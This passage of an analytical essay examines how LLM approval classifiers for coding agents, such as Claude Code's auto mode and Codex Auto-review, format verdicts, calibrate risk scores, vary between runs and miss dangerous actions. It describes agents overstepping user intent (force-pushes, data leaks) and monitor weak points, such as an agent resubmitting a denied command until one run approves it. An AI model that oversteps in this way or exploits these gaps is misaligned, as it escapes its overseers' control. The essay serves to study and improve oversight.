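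corrected score = F_H⁻¹(F_J(score)),

where F_J gives the share of the judge's ratings at or below a score, and F_H does the same for human ratings. If 60% of the judge's ratings are 4 or lower, and the 60th percentile of the human ratings is 3, then a 4 from the judge becomes a 3. This reduced the typical error by 31%, to 0.53 points.

The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. Most of the methods couldn't have improved it, because they never reverse the order of two scores. Such a correction also can't undo the loss of recall that Apple found, because the confident mistakes stay at the top of the list even though their scores change.

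The corrections needed little data, since using all the available labels instead of a tenth of them reduced the error by only 4.3%. But no method worked well on a dataset where every item had its own rubric, which suggests fitting separate corrections for different kinds of request, such as deleting files and sending data. The methods also learned from ordinary quality ratings, where every example is informative, whereas a random sample of 200 requests to an approval model might contain only two dangerous ones.

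### What "below 80" means

The rule at the start of this section approves any request with a risk score below 80. If the score really were a percentage chance of harm, the rule would be reckless. Suppose that letting a dangerous request through costs M and blocking a harmless one costs B. For a request with risk p, approving is better when p × M is less than (1 − p) × B, that is, when

p < B / (B + M).

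An 80% threshold for blocking requests is right only if blocking a harmless request is four times as bad as running a dangerous one. If running the dangerous one is 99 times as bad, the threshold should be 1%. A rule that blocks at a score of 80 can still work well, but only because the model's 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of danger. The actual chance has to be measured as the share of requests with that score that turned out to be dangerous.

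That count depends on how common danger is. Half the texts in Hu's test were harmful. Suppose a developer corrects a model's scores on a similarly balanced set, so that 80% of cases scored 0.8 are harmful (odds of 4 to 1). If only 1% of real requests are dangerous, the odds for the same score fall to 4 to 99, or a risk of about 4%. This assumes that the dangerous and harmless requests otherwise resemble those in the balanced set. A developer who collects extra dangerous examples because they are rare therefore has to adjust the scores for the real rate.

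Because scores cluster on a few values, the threshold is less precise than it looks. If a model only writes 15, 35, 75, 85 and 95, every threshold from 76 to 85 produces the same decisions. Raising the threshold from 85 to 86 then approves every request that scored 85, including the force-push.

A threshold on `confidence` can do less than one on `risk_score`. *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026), a study of German climate news, used a JSON object with a reason, a classification and a confidence, in that order. It then changed low-confidence positive classifications to negative, testing thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. In an approval system, the same procedure would reduce false alarms by turning low-confidence denials into approvals, but no threshold would catch a dangerous request that the model had approved. To do that, the developer would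 also need to block low-confidence approvals.

Any change to the schema can shift the scores while the threshold stays the same. Chen and colleagues found that moving the score ahead of the reasons sharply lowered one GPT-4 model's ratings, and a shift like that could move most requests across a threshold. A new range for the field, a switch from stated numbers to token probabilities or a new version of the model could do the same. A developer could limit the disruption by matching percentiles. If 3% of last month's requests scored 80 or more under the old schema, the developer can score the same requests under the new one and choose a threshold that blocks as close to 3% as the clustered values allow. This keeps the number of blocked requests steady, but they may not be the same requests. The developer would need labelled cases to check whether the new schema catches as many of the dangerous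 ones.

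## Does structure make verdicts more consistent?

A schema ensures that every verdict on the force-push has the same fields, but one run may still return "deny" and the next "approve". The verdict can also change when the developer rewrites the prompt, or when the model rates the risk from 1 to 5 instead of answering yes or no. These inconsistencies have different causes, and a model can show one without the others.

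### Measuring each kind

The flip rate is a simple measure of consistency across repeated runs. It is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If an approval model judges the force-push ten times and denies it seven times, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 47%. Averaging over many requests gives a flip rate for the model. Reporting the share of requests on which the verdict ever changed also helps, because a low average can hide a few requests that the model decides almost at random. That share grows with the number of runs, so it can be compared only between tests that use the same number of runs.

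The switch rate for rewordings is the share of requests whose verdict changes when the developer changes one thing in the prompt. Some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same, as GPT-5.6 Luna's did on identical rubric requests, so the developer also needs the switch rate between two runs of the same prompt.

To compare scales, the developer first converts the scores to a common range. A score r on a scale from a to b becomes

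z = (r − a) / (b − a),

so a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0.75. The developer can then measure how far scores move on average and how many requests change category. If one of the scales is yes or no, the result also depends on which ratings count as a yes. Suppose a model denies every request that it rates 4 or 5 and approves the rest. A developer who counts a 3 as a denial will find disagreements that come only from the choice of cutoff. Trying each cutoff and keeping the one with the fewest disagreements avoids this.

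### The same request, ten times

Developers often try to make a grader repeatable by fixing the model version and setting the temperature to zero, which tells the software to pick the most probable token at every step. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested how well this works. Four models on Google's cloud platform compared chatbots' answers with a reference answer and chose the better one or called a tie. The answers came from ten chatbots responding to two sets of user requests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Each model judged every comparison ten times, with these flip rates:

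| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |

Most verdicts stayed the same across runs. Gemini's verdict changed on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed. These changes mostly average out in a ranking of chatbots. Across Gemini's runs, none of the ten chatbots switched between beating the reference overall and losing to it. The changes don't average out in an approval system, because each verdict decides whether a command runs. An agent may also resubmit a command after a denial. If the model denies the force-push 70% of the time and the agent submits it three times, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.7³ = 66%.

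Ayyagari suggests several possible causes of the flips, including tiny rounding differences when a server processes many requests together, but did not test them. The servers may also have reused stored answers for some repeated requests. If so, the true flip rates are higher, and part of the gap between Haiku and the others may come from reused answers rather than steadier judgement.

### What the schema fixed

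In a pilot study, Ayyagari let the models write their verdicts in free text, and about 24% of Gemini's responses hit the 4,096-token limit before giving a verdict. An explanation normally takes a few hundred tokens, so Ayyagari thinks the model got stuck repeating itself because the pilot allowed only 128 tokens for hidden reasoning. The main experiment used a schema with an explanation followed by a verdict, and at least 99.8% of each model's verdicts were valid.

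Ayyagari left missing verdicts out of the flip rates, but an approval system that fails closed would treat each one as a denial. Suppose a model would always approve a request, but 24% of its responses, at random, are unreadable. Two runs would then lead to different outcomes 2 × 0.24 × 0.76 = 36% of the time, even though every readable verdict is an approval. In the pilot the figure would have been lower, because most comparisons kept at least nine of their ten verdicts. A schema that prevents unreadable responses removes all the variation they cause.

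It is less clear whether the schema also made the judgements steadier. Gemini's flip rate was 6.2% to 7.6% in the free-text pilot with two answer orders and 4.9% in the main experiment, which used the schema on Arena-Hard. Haiku's fell from 2.9% to 0.13%. But the pilot compared two similar Gemini models, whereas the main experiment compared ten varied models with an old version of GPT-4, so many of the main experiment's comparisons were probably easier. Judging the same comparisons with and without the schema would have separated the schema's effect from that of easier comparisons.

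Masking can even make outcomes less repeatable. In the earlier example of a system that fails closed, the mask raised the force-push's chance of executing from 30% to 60%. Two runs therefore have different outcomes 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time with the mask and 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time without it.

### A different prompt

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models grade 600 answers to very difficult questions. The models saw the correct answer and returned a JSON object saying whether the candidate answer was right. The prompt came in three versions, from a bare instruction to a long text with principles, a procedure and examples. These versions differed by more than wording, but switching between them changed only 2.5% of the verdicts on average. On the 47 answers that divided the graders most, it changed 17.5%. Switching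 to a different model changed 4.1% of all verdicts and 36.5% of those on the 47 divisive answers.

The prompt had little effect on the number of errors but a large effect on their direction. Wrong answers that the grader accepted made up 81.3% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. Like accuracy, a switch rate doesn't show direction, so a developer should count changes from "deny" to "approve" separately from changes the other way.

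The accuracy figures are somewhat uncertain, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the graders' own label as the correct answer whenever at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model and settings agreed. A mistake that nearly all of them made would therefore count as correct. All the graders answered in JSON, so the experiment can't show whether free text would have been more or less stable.

### A different scale

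Changing the scale has a larger effect. In *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024) asked five models to rate responses for harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, and measured agreement between scales with Krippendorff's alpha. Ratings from 1 to 5 agreed fairly well with ratings from 1 to 10, and less well with a five-step scale in words, from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". Yes-or-no answers agreed poorly with ratings from 1 to 10 on every criterion. Four of the models had only 7 billion parameters and the fifth was GPT-3.5 Turbo, so current models could be more consistent.

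Newer models still have the problem. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna, score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity in JSON. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, with or without negative numbers, and allowed either decimals or only whole numbers. They converted the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and split it into three equal categories. Changing one feature of the scale moved the average score by about 0.10 and put about 20% of texts in a different category. For toxicity, the task closest to risk, 29% to 40% of texts changed category.

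Scales with negative numbers caused the most trouble for toxicity ratings. On a scale from −5 to 5, a harmless text should get −5, but the models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic". A mildly toxic text might then get a 2, which converts to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and falls in the highest category, whereas a 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 converts to 0.2. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that a scale from −3 to 3 made toxicity ratings too high. A risk score should therefore start at zero or one.

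Rounding causes some of the disagreement between scales. A score of 0.30 is in the lowest third, but on a three-point scale it rounds to 0.5, which is in the middle third. If scores were spread evenly, rounding to three points would change the category of 17% of texts, and rounding to 21 points would change less than 2%. Yet switching from decimals to whole numbers changed 18% to 20% of the categories at every scale length, so rounding can't be the main cause. Ordinary variation between runs probably explains some of the rest.

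Adding a rubric, which had the models score several aspects of each text before giving a final score, made almost no difference to how sensitive the final score was to the scale. This suggests that the sensitivity comes more from turning a judgement into a number than from vague criteria. More reasoning slightly reduced the sensitivity in the three open-weight models that Jo and colleagues tested.

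No scale has proved best for every task. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models and twelve graduate students rate the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher. The correlation between the models' average and the students' average was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.840 from 0 to 100 and 0.805 from 0 to 10. On 25 items about toxic language, it ranged only from 0.832 to 0.862, and a difference that small on so few items doesn't justify choosing one scale over another.

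Vaugrante and Hagendorff found instead that finer scales were slightly better. On their sentiment and toxicity ratings, the average error was 0.44 points on a seven-point range when the models used 0–1 or 0–100, and 0.55 when they used 1–7 or −3 to 3. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a model could answer 3.7 out of 5. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's coarser scales required whole numbers, which can't match an average human rating such as 3.4. A developer who adopts a 0–5 scale because of Li and colleagues' result should let the schema accept decimals.

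### One judgement, several outputs

These results leave open whether a model judges a text differently on each scale or makes one judgement and expresses it inconsistently. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* by examining the internals of five open-weight models. In their main example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, the model could be applying a strict cutoff for "Yes", but a program would still treat the pair differently depending on which format it used.

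Feldhus and colleagues used pairs of prompts that had the same length but deserved opposite ratings. They estimated how much each connection between the model's internal components contributed to the difference in expected rating, which is the sum of each rating multiplied by its probability. To test whether the most important connections were enough to produce the difference, they ran the model on one prompt and copied in the activity from the other along only those connections. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference.

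Feldhus and colleagues next traced the same examples with a question that called for a label, such as yes or no. They found that some components, mostly in the middle and later layers, mattered for both ratings and labels, and they call these the latent evaluator. Other components, mostly near the output, mattered for only one format. The researchers call these task formatters. For Gemma-3-12B's judgements of grammar, for instance, they analysed 17 attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. Three mattered for both formats, nine only for ratings and five only for labels.

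Feldhus and colleagues set the output of the shared components to zero to test whether the models rely on them for judging, and the models' ratings collapsed. Removing parts of a model usually damages everything it does, so they also measured the loss of factual knowledge and compared it with the loss from removing the same number of random components. Qwen2.5-7B's score on clinical knowledge questions fell from 78% to 48% without the shared components and to 20% without the random ones. So the shared components seem more important for judging than for recalling facts, although a loss of 30 points is still large.

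Gemma-3-12B was the exception. Removing the shared components cut its accuracy on the same questions from 79% to 18%, while removing random components cut it to 56%. In that model, judgement and factual knowledge seem to depend on some of the same components.

In the last test, Feldhus and colleagues tried to move a judgement from one format to another. They recorded the activity of the shared components during a prompt that deserved the top rating, then inserted it while the model answered a yes-or-no question that would normally get a "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to the positive label at least 99% of the time on four of the five tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it worked 97% of the time on sentence similarity but no more than about 5% on the other four tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, it worked on at most a quarter of the examples in any task.

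Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to formatters that don't accept the inserted signal. They acknowledge that the signal itself might differ between formats in those cases. However, they also shifted the output by adjusting a single direction in the shared components' activity, which supports their account. The evidence that a model makes one judgement and then expresses it in different formats is therefore strong for Qwen2.5-7B and more tentative for the other models.

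The study's setup also differs considerably from an approval model's. The largest of the five models had 27 billion parameters, and the tasks were grammar, logical relations between sentences, sentence similarity, restaurant-style reviews and preferences between answers. None of the tasks was specific to safety, and the models wrote plain ratings and labels instead of JSON. If the same split exists in approval models, a new risk scale could change the verdict on the force-push while the model's underlying assessment stays the same. A developer needs access to the model's internals to read that assessment directly. A developer who has only token probabilities can compute the expected rating, which worked better than the internal signal on the reviews.

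### Wrong every time

Suppose an approval model treats any request to tidy the history as permission to force-push. It approves the command in all ten runs, under every prompt wording and on every scale. Its verdicts are perfectly consistent by all three measures, even though each approval causes a colleague to lose work.

In Ayyagari's experiment with ten chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as the judge, ranked its own answers above those of Qwen3-235B in all ten runs. The three Claude models ranked Qwen3-235B above Gemini in all of their runs. If one chatbot's answers were better, either Gemini or all three Claude models were wrong every time. Gemini may favour its own answers, or the models may have reacted differently to answers that the length limit had cut short.

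*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured both consistency and agreement with people on a task closer to approving actions. The model o4-mini judged whether an agent's next action was faithful to its instructions, its history and what it could see on the screen. In one case, an agent sent a password to the wrong person because it assumed that an earlier click had worked. When o4-mini judged a sample of 160 cases again, its verdicts matched its earlier ones 82% to 85% of the time, but matched human labels only 76% of the time. Perfect consistency would not by itself have raised its agreement with the human labels.

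### What voting can repair

A developer can ask for several verdicts on each request and take the majority. How much this helps depends on how often the model is right about that particular request. If the force-push is dangerous and the runs are independent, the results are as follows:

| Chance of denial in one run | Chance that two runs disagree | Majority of five denies | At least one of five denies |
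|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 18% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 42% | 84% | almost 100% |
| 40% | 48% | 32% | 92% |
| 10% | 18% | 1% | 41% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Voting makes the verdict that a model already favours for a request more likely. This reduces errors on dangerous requests that the model usually denies and increases them on those it usually approves. The flip rate is the same whether the model denies a request 90% of the time or 10% of the time, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases.

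Blocking a request if any run denies it catches more dangerous requests but also adds false positives, as does blocking a request if it fails any rubric criterion. If each run randomly denies 2% of harmless requests, five runs would block 9.6% of them. No voting rule can catch a dangerous request that the model approves in every run.

Lee, Hong and Thorne's results fit this pattern. The researchers averaged five ratings from each model and compared the averages with GPT-4's ratings. For harmlessness, averaging raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.52 for Llama 2, but only from 0.64 to 0.65 for Mistral, which was already the most repeatable of the five models. The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't show whether averaging brought the ratings closer to human judgement. Averaging would also do little for a model as repeatable as Haiku, because its five votes would nearly always be identical.

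A finer rating scale can help more than extra votes, with fewer model calls. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro monitored agents for signs of hidden goals. Averaging five yes-or-no answers raised its score for ranking cases at low false positive rates from 0.269 to 0.495, but a single rating from 1 to 10 reached 0.905.

Combining different models can cancel errors that remain when one model is run repeatedly. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged the ratings of three models, the average deviation from human ratings fell by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. Much of that gain probably came from combining models that rated too high with models that rated too low. Averaging would not correct a mistake that all three share. For example, if the agent's history doesn't show that colleagues use the branch, three different models may all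 approve the force-push.

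## How do deployed approval models structure their verdicts, and how well do they work?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the designs and error rates of the models that approve their coding agents' actions. Anthropic's model gives most of its verdicts as a single token, while OpenAI's reviewer fills in a structured assessment for every request it receives.

### Claude Code's two stages

Auto mode lets Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work without asking the user to approve each step. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can always read and search files and can edit files inside the project. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic measured its error rates.

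The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of the commands. Its prompt has more than twenty default rules on what to block, including force-pushing over a project's history, and exceptions such as pushing to the branch the agent is working on. The force-push in the earlier examples could fall under both a rule and an exception, so the verdict would depend on the next step in the prompt, deciding whether the user authorised the action.

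The first stage is a one-token filter, and the second reasons in writing about whatever the first flags. Both use the same prompt except for the final instruction, which tells the model to err on the side of blocking in the first stage and to reason carefully in the second. Because the rest of the prompt is identical, the service can reuse nearly all of its processing from the first stage, and the second adds little computation beyond the reasoning itself.

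Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It measured false negatives on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data somewhere it shouldn't go:

| | First stage alone | Both stages | Flagged actions that the second stage clears |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 95% |
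| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% | 11% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% |

The last column follows from the other two. The first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions and 0.4% remain blocked after the second, so the second stage clears (8.5 − 0.4) / 8.5 = 95% of the false alarms. The first stage flags 93.4% of the dangerous, overeager actions and 83% remain blocked, so the second stage clears (93.4 − 83) / 93.4 = 11% of the ones the first stage flagged.

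The figures for overeager actions are rough because there are only 52 cases. The 17% miss rate is about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic used the same cases to tune the first stage, so that stage's 6.6% miss rate may be too low. On the much larger synthetic set, the miss rate also roughly tripled when the second stage was added.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took the request "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewriting the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm.

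### What changed between the stages

The final instruction lets the model reason and also drops the direction to err towards blocking, so the table's comparison of one-token and reasoned verdicts doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A model told to err towards blocking would probably block more of everything, with or without reasoning.

Separating the two effects would require testing a single-token filter without the cautious instruction and a reasoning stage with it. A third test could use the filter alone and raise the probability of "yes" required to block an action until it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. If it then missed fewer than 17% of the overeager ones, the reasoning stage would be making the verdicts worse. This is plausible because the Apple researchers found that reasoning lowered recall when false alarms had to be rare. Anthropic reports none of these comparisons.

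It did compare different inputs, which also changed the errors. When the classifier read the agent's messages and command output, it did worse on the overeager cases. When it read only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A developer who changes the schema and the input together therefore can't attribute the result to the schema.

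### When danger is rare

Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and Anthropic's rates for real actions apply:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless actions blocked | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Share of blocked actions that are dangerous | 1.1% | 17% |

The second stage prevents 809 needless blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. It is therefore worth having unless a dangerous action costs more than about 780 times as much as a needless block. That ratio depends heavily on how common danger is. If π is the share of actions that are dangerous, the break-even ratio is

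(0.085 − 0.004) × (1 − π) / ((0.17 − 0.066) × π).

If one action in 100 is dangerous, the ratio is about 77, and if one in 10,000 is, it is about 7,800. Neither company has published the true share of dangerous actions, so a developer has to guess it or estimate it from incidents.

A needless block can waste very little time, because the agent receives the classifier's reason and usually finds another way. If that takes ten seconds, 780 needless blocks waste a little over two hours. A force-push that erases a colleague's work could easily waste more than that. On this arithmetic alone, the cautious filter might be the better choice.

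But frequent blocks also require users to step in again. Claude Code turns to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. At a false positive rate of 8.5%, a session would reach 20 denials after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 at a rate of 0.4%. Users who face too many interruptions tend to turn the protection off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let Codex run any command beginning with "python". If false alarms drive users to settings like these, they can cause more damage than the misses the cautious filter was meant to prevent.

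### Auto mode and human reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers did coding tasks in a special environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones.

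Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocks | Auto mode allows | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester rejects | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode stopped by itself. The testers rejected 15% of the commands auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. As their attention faded, their rejection rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

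The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers do, because the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike a force-push that looks like part of the job. The comparison gives only the rate for dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the testers or auto mode would have stopped. It is good evidence that auto mode is better than approving commands out of habit, but weak evidence about how it compares with a programmer who reads every command. Anthropic concedes in its earlier article that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for that programmer.

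Data from real use points the same way but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their habits and work. The comparison also relies on a model's grading of harm and covers only flagged sessions.

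### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Auto-review covers fewer actions, because a command that stays inside Codex's sandbox needs no approval. A request to leave the sandbox goes to a separate reviewing agent. According to OpenAI, this agent reads the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and the relevant commands with their output. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. If an earlier command listed the contributors to the branch, the reviewer's input could therefore include information about the colleagues. Claude Code's classifier would not receive that output, although Anthropic now gives it some facts directly, such as whether a push would go to a public or private repository.

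The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues tested in spring 2026 ran on GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort. It caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved.

The remaining 0.9% may include some correct denials, because users approve almost everything, so it is not quite a false positive rate. It also covers only requests to leave the sandbox. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the seven denials were about 1% of the reviewed requests but only 0.07% of all actions. Anthropic's 0.4% comes from a different mix of actions, so comparing it with the 0.9% doesn't show which system blocks harmless work less often.

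Even if all 720 reviewed requests in the snapshot were harmless, a 0.9% denial rate on harmless requests would produce six or seven denials. The seven actual denials could therefore all be false alarms or all be correct, and someone would have to examine them to find out.

The 90.3% recall may also be higher than the reviewer would achieve on real overeager actions. Anthropic's classifier caught 94.3% of synthetic examples of data leaks but only 83% of real overeager actions, although the two test sets also cover different kinds of danger. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by August, so the current rates may be higher or lower.

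### From one score to separate fields

The first version of the reviewer, which OpenAI called the guardian, based its decision on a single number. The code is in *Add guardian approval MVP*, a change to Codex from March 2026 that survives in a public mirror of OpenAI's repository. For the force-push, the guardian might have returned this:

```json
{
  "risk_level": "high",
  "risk_score": 75,
  "rationale": "The command may overwrite work by other people.",
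  "evidence": [
    {
      "message": "The user asked for a tidier history.",
      "why": "This does not clearly cover replacing the shared copy."
    }
  ]
}
```

The values are invented, but the fields are real, and none of the fields holds a decision. The program approved any request with a score below 80, so it would have run this command. According to a comment in the code, the rule approves only low-risk and medium-risk actions, but the program checked only the score and used `risk_level` for the message it displayed. The schema didn't require a "high" rating to come with a score of 80 or more, and the prompt didn't mention the cut-off.

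The score also combined danger with permission. Under the prompt's rules, an explicit request for the exact action should materially lower the risk, but not enough to override a clear danger to data or systems. A score of 60 could therefore mean a moderately dangerous command that nobody had requested or a very dangerous one that the user had explicitly requested. An auditor would have needed the rationale to tell which.

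The order of the fields is uncertain too. Both the code and the example in the prompt list the level and the score before the reasons. However, the Rust library that builds the schema sorts field names alphabetically unless an option to preserve their order is turned on, and that option was left for later, according to the notes on this change. OpenAI's service may therefore have received the fields as `evidence`, `rationale`, `risk_level`, `risk_score`, with the reasons first. The prompt and the enforced schema would then have unintentionally specified different orders. The effect may have been small, because the reviewer could also use hidden reasoning.

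Later versions separate risk from authorisation. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* lists fields for status, risk level, authorisation and rationale, but it describes the messages that Codex sends to its apps, so it doesn't show whether the model writes the status or the program works it out from the other fields. OpenAI confirms in its documentation that a review can show a risk level and an assessment of the user's authorisation alongside its status. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes approval as depending on both risk and authorisation.

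Separate fields for risk and authorisation allow rules that a single cut-off cannot express, such as Codex's rule that a user's authorisation can permit a high-risk action but never a critical one. With one score, strong enough permission could bring even a critical action below the cut-off of 80. Separate fields also make it easier to find the mistake behind most of Anthropic's misses, because an auditor could search for high-risk approvals and check whether the authorisation rating was justified.

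It is unknown whether the new fields made the verdicts more accurate. OpenAI's published error rates don't compare the two designs, and the model, prompt and policy may all have changed along with the schema.

### When the reviewer gives no answer

In the March code, a failed review counted as a denial. If the reviewer could not start, took more than 90 seconds or returned unreadable output, the program filled in a risk level of "high" and a score of 100. If the model wrapped its JSON in prose, the program still tried to parse the text from the first opening brace to the last closing one.

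Failing closed is a safe way to handle the action, but it can distort the records. Anyone who later used those scores to check whether high risk ratings predicted harm would count every outage among the most dangerous requests, unless they filtered out entries whose rationales mentioned a failure.

Codex now reports timeouts separately and tells the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. The action still doesn't run. Other review failures also block the action. If 1% of reviews failed this way, they would block about as many harmless requests as the reviewer's own judgement does at a denial rate of 0.9%.

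Failing closed makes less sense when a person makes the decision anyway. An experimental Codex feature from October 2025, recorded in *codex-app-server* (2025), had a model summarize a command and assess its risk for the person deciding whether to approve it. If the model failed or took longer than five seconds, the person got the ordinary approval prompt without the assessment.

### A shared format for content moderation

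Content moderation uses similar structures. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail is a software library that gives developers one way to call many safety classifiers. These include gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight OpenAI model that judges text against a policy the developer writes. The library's documentation, *Types*, defines a single result format for every classifier. In its example, `valid` is true, `explanation` is "Content is safe" and `score` is 0.05.

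The shared output format lets a developer replace one classifier with another without rewriting the program. But the two classifiers' scores may not mean the same thing, so a platform that blocks everything above 0.5 would have to choose its threshold again after switching.

This form also needs to convey less information than Codex's. A moderator mostly needs to know whether a post breaks the rules, and the post's author can't authorise an exception. An approval model has to judge both the action and the user's wishes, so a two-way answer leaves out more. Moderation mistakes are also often easier to reverse, because a platform can restore a post it wrongly removed or take down one it missed. The platform may therefore be able to accept more errors of both kinds than a system that approves deletions.

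### When a person must decide

Both coding agents involve a person mainly after repeated denials. Codex stops the current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve a denied action for one retry. *prompt changes to guardian*, an early revision of the reviewer, already allowed a rejected action to go ahead if the user explicitly approved it after learning of the risk. In the current version, the reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

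These rules count denials and ignore how unsure the model was. They can let through harmless actions that the model wrongly denied and stop an agent that keeps trying after denials, but they can't catch a dangerous action that the model approved, because nobody is asked about it. In the example with 10 dangerous actions, the 1.7 that the model missed would run without the user seeing a prompt.

Some actions should therefore go to a person whatever the model's verdict. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that real customers depend on. Its classifier is also designed never to approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Fixed rules like these suit actions where one mistake is very harmful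 and requests are rare enough for a person to read each one.

A person is also the best judge of consent. The programmer knows whether "tidy up the history" was meant to include replacing the shared copy, which the model has to infer. But that knowledge helps only if the programmer reads the prompt. In OpenAI's snapshot, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, whereas Auto-review left only three requests for the user. People may well read three prompts more carefully than 720. The decline in the testers' attention over a session supports this, but neither company has measured it. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. This suggests that people engage with some questions, although they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

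### Whether a written rationale helps

A rationale could help most with questions of consent. If the approval prompt read "This replaces the shared copy, and you asked only for a tidier history", the programmer would see at once which assumption to check. Shown only the command, someone unfamiliar with Git might not realise that it could overwrite a colleague's work.

A rationale could also make the person less careful. A confident explanation of why a command is safe gives a tired user a reason to stop reading, and the explanation may contain the mistake the user is there to catch. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports whether a rationale improves people's decisions. Anthropic could test this by repeating its experiment with paid testers and showing half of them a rationale with each prompt. Some of the rationales would have to be wrong for the experiment to measure the harm as well as the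 benefit.

For now, written rationales are most clearly useful for checking decisions afterwards. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* describes an AI system that examines Codex's logs, including approval decisions, when a security alert comes in, and passes its analysis to the security team. Such a check can also look for dangerous actions that the reviewer approved, but only where the reviewer recorded reasons.

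Of the 10,000 actions in the earlier example, Claude Code's first stage would approve about 9,142 with a single token and no explanation, and fewer than one of these would be dangerous on average. The second stage would approve about 810 after reasoning, and about one would be dangerous. An auditor who picked approvals at random would have to read nearly 14,000 from the first stage to find one dangerous action, but only about 780 from the second. The second stage's reasoning could also show the auditor how the model had misread the user's consent.

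## How can one test whether a new format has changed a risk classifier?

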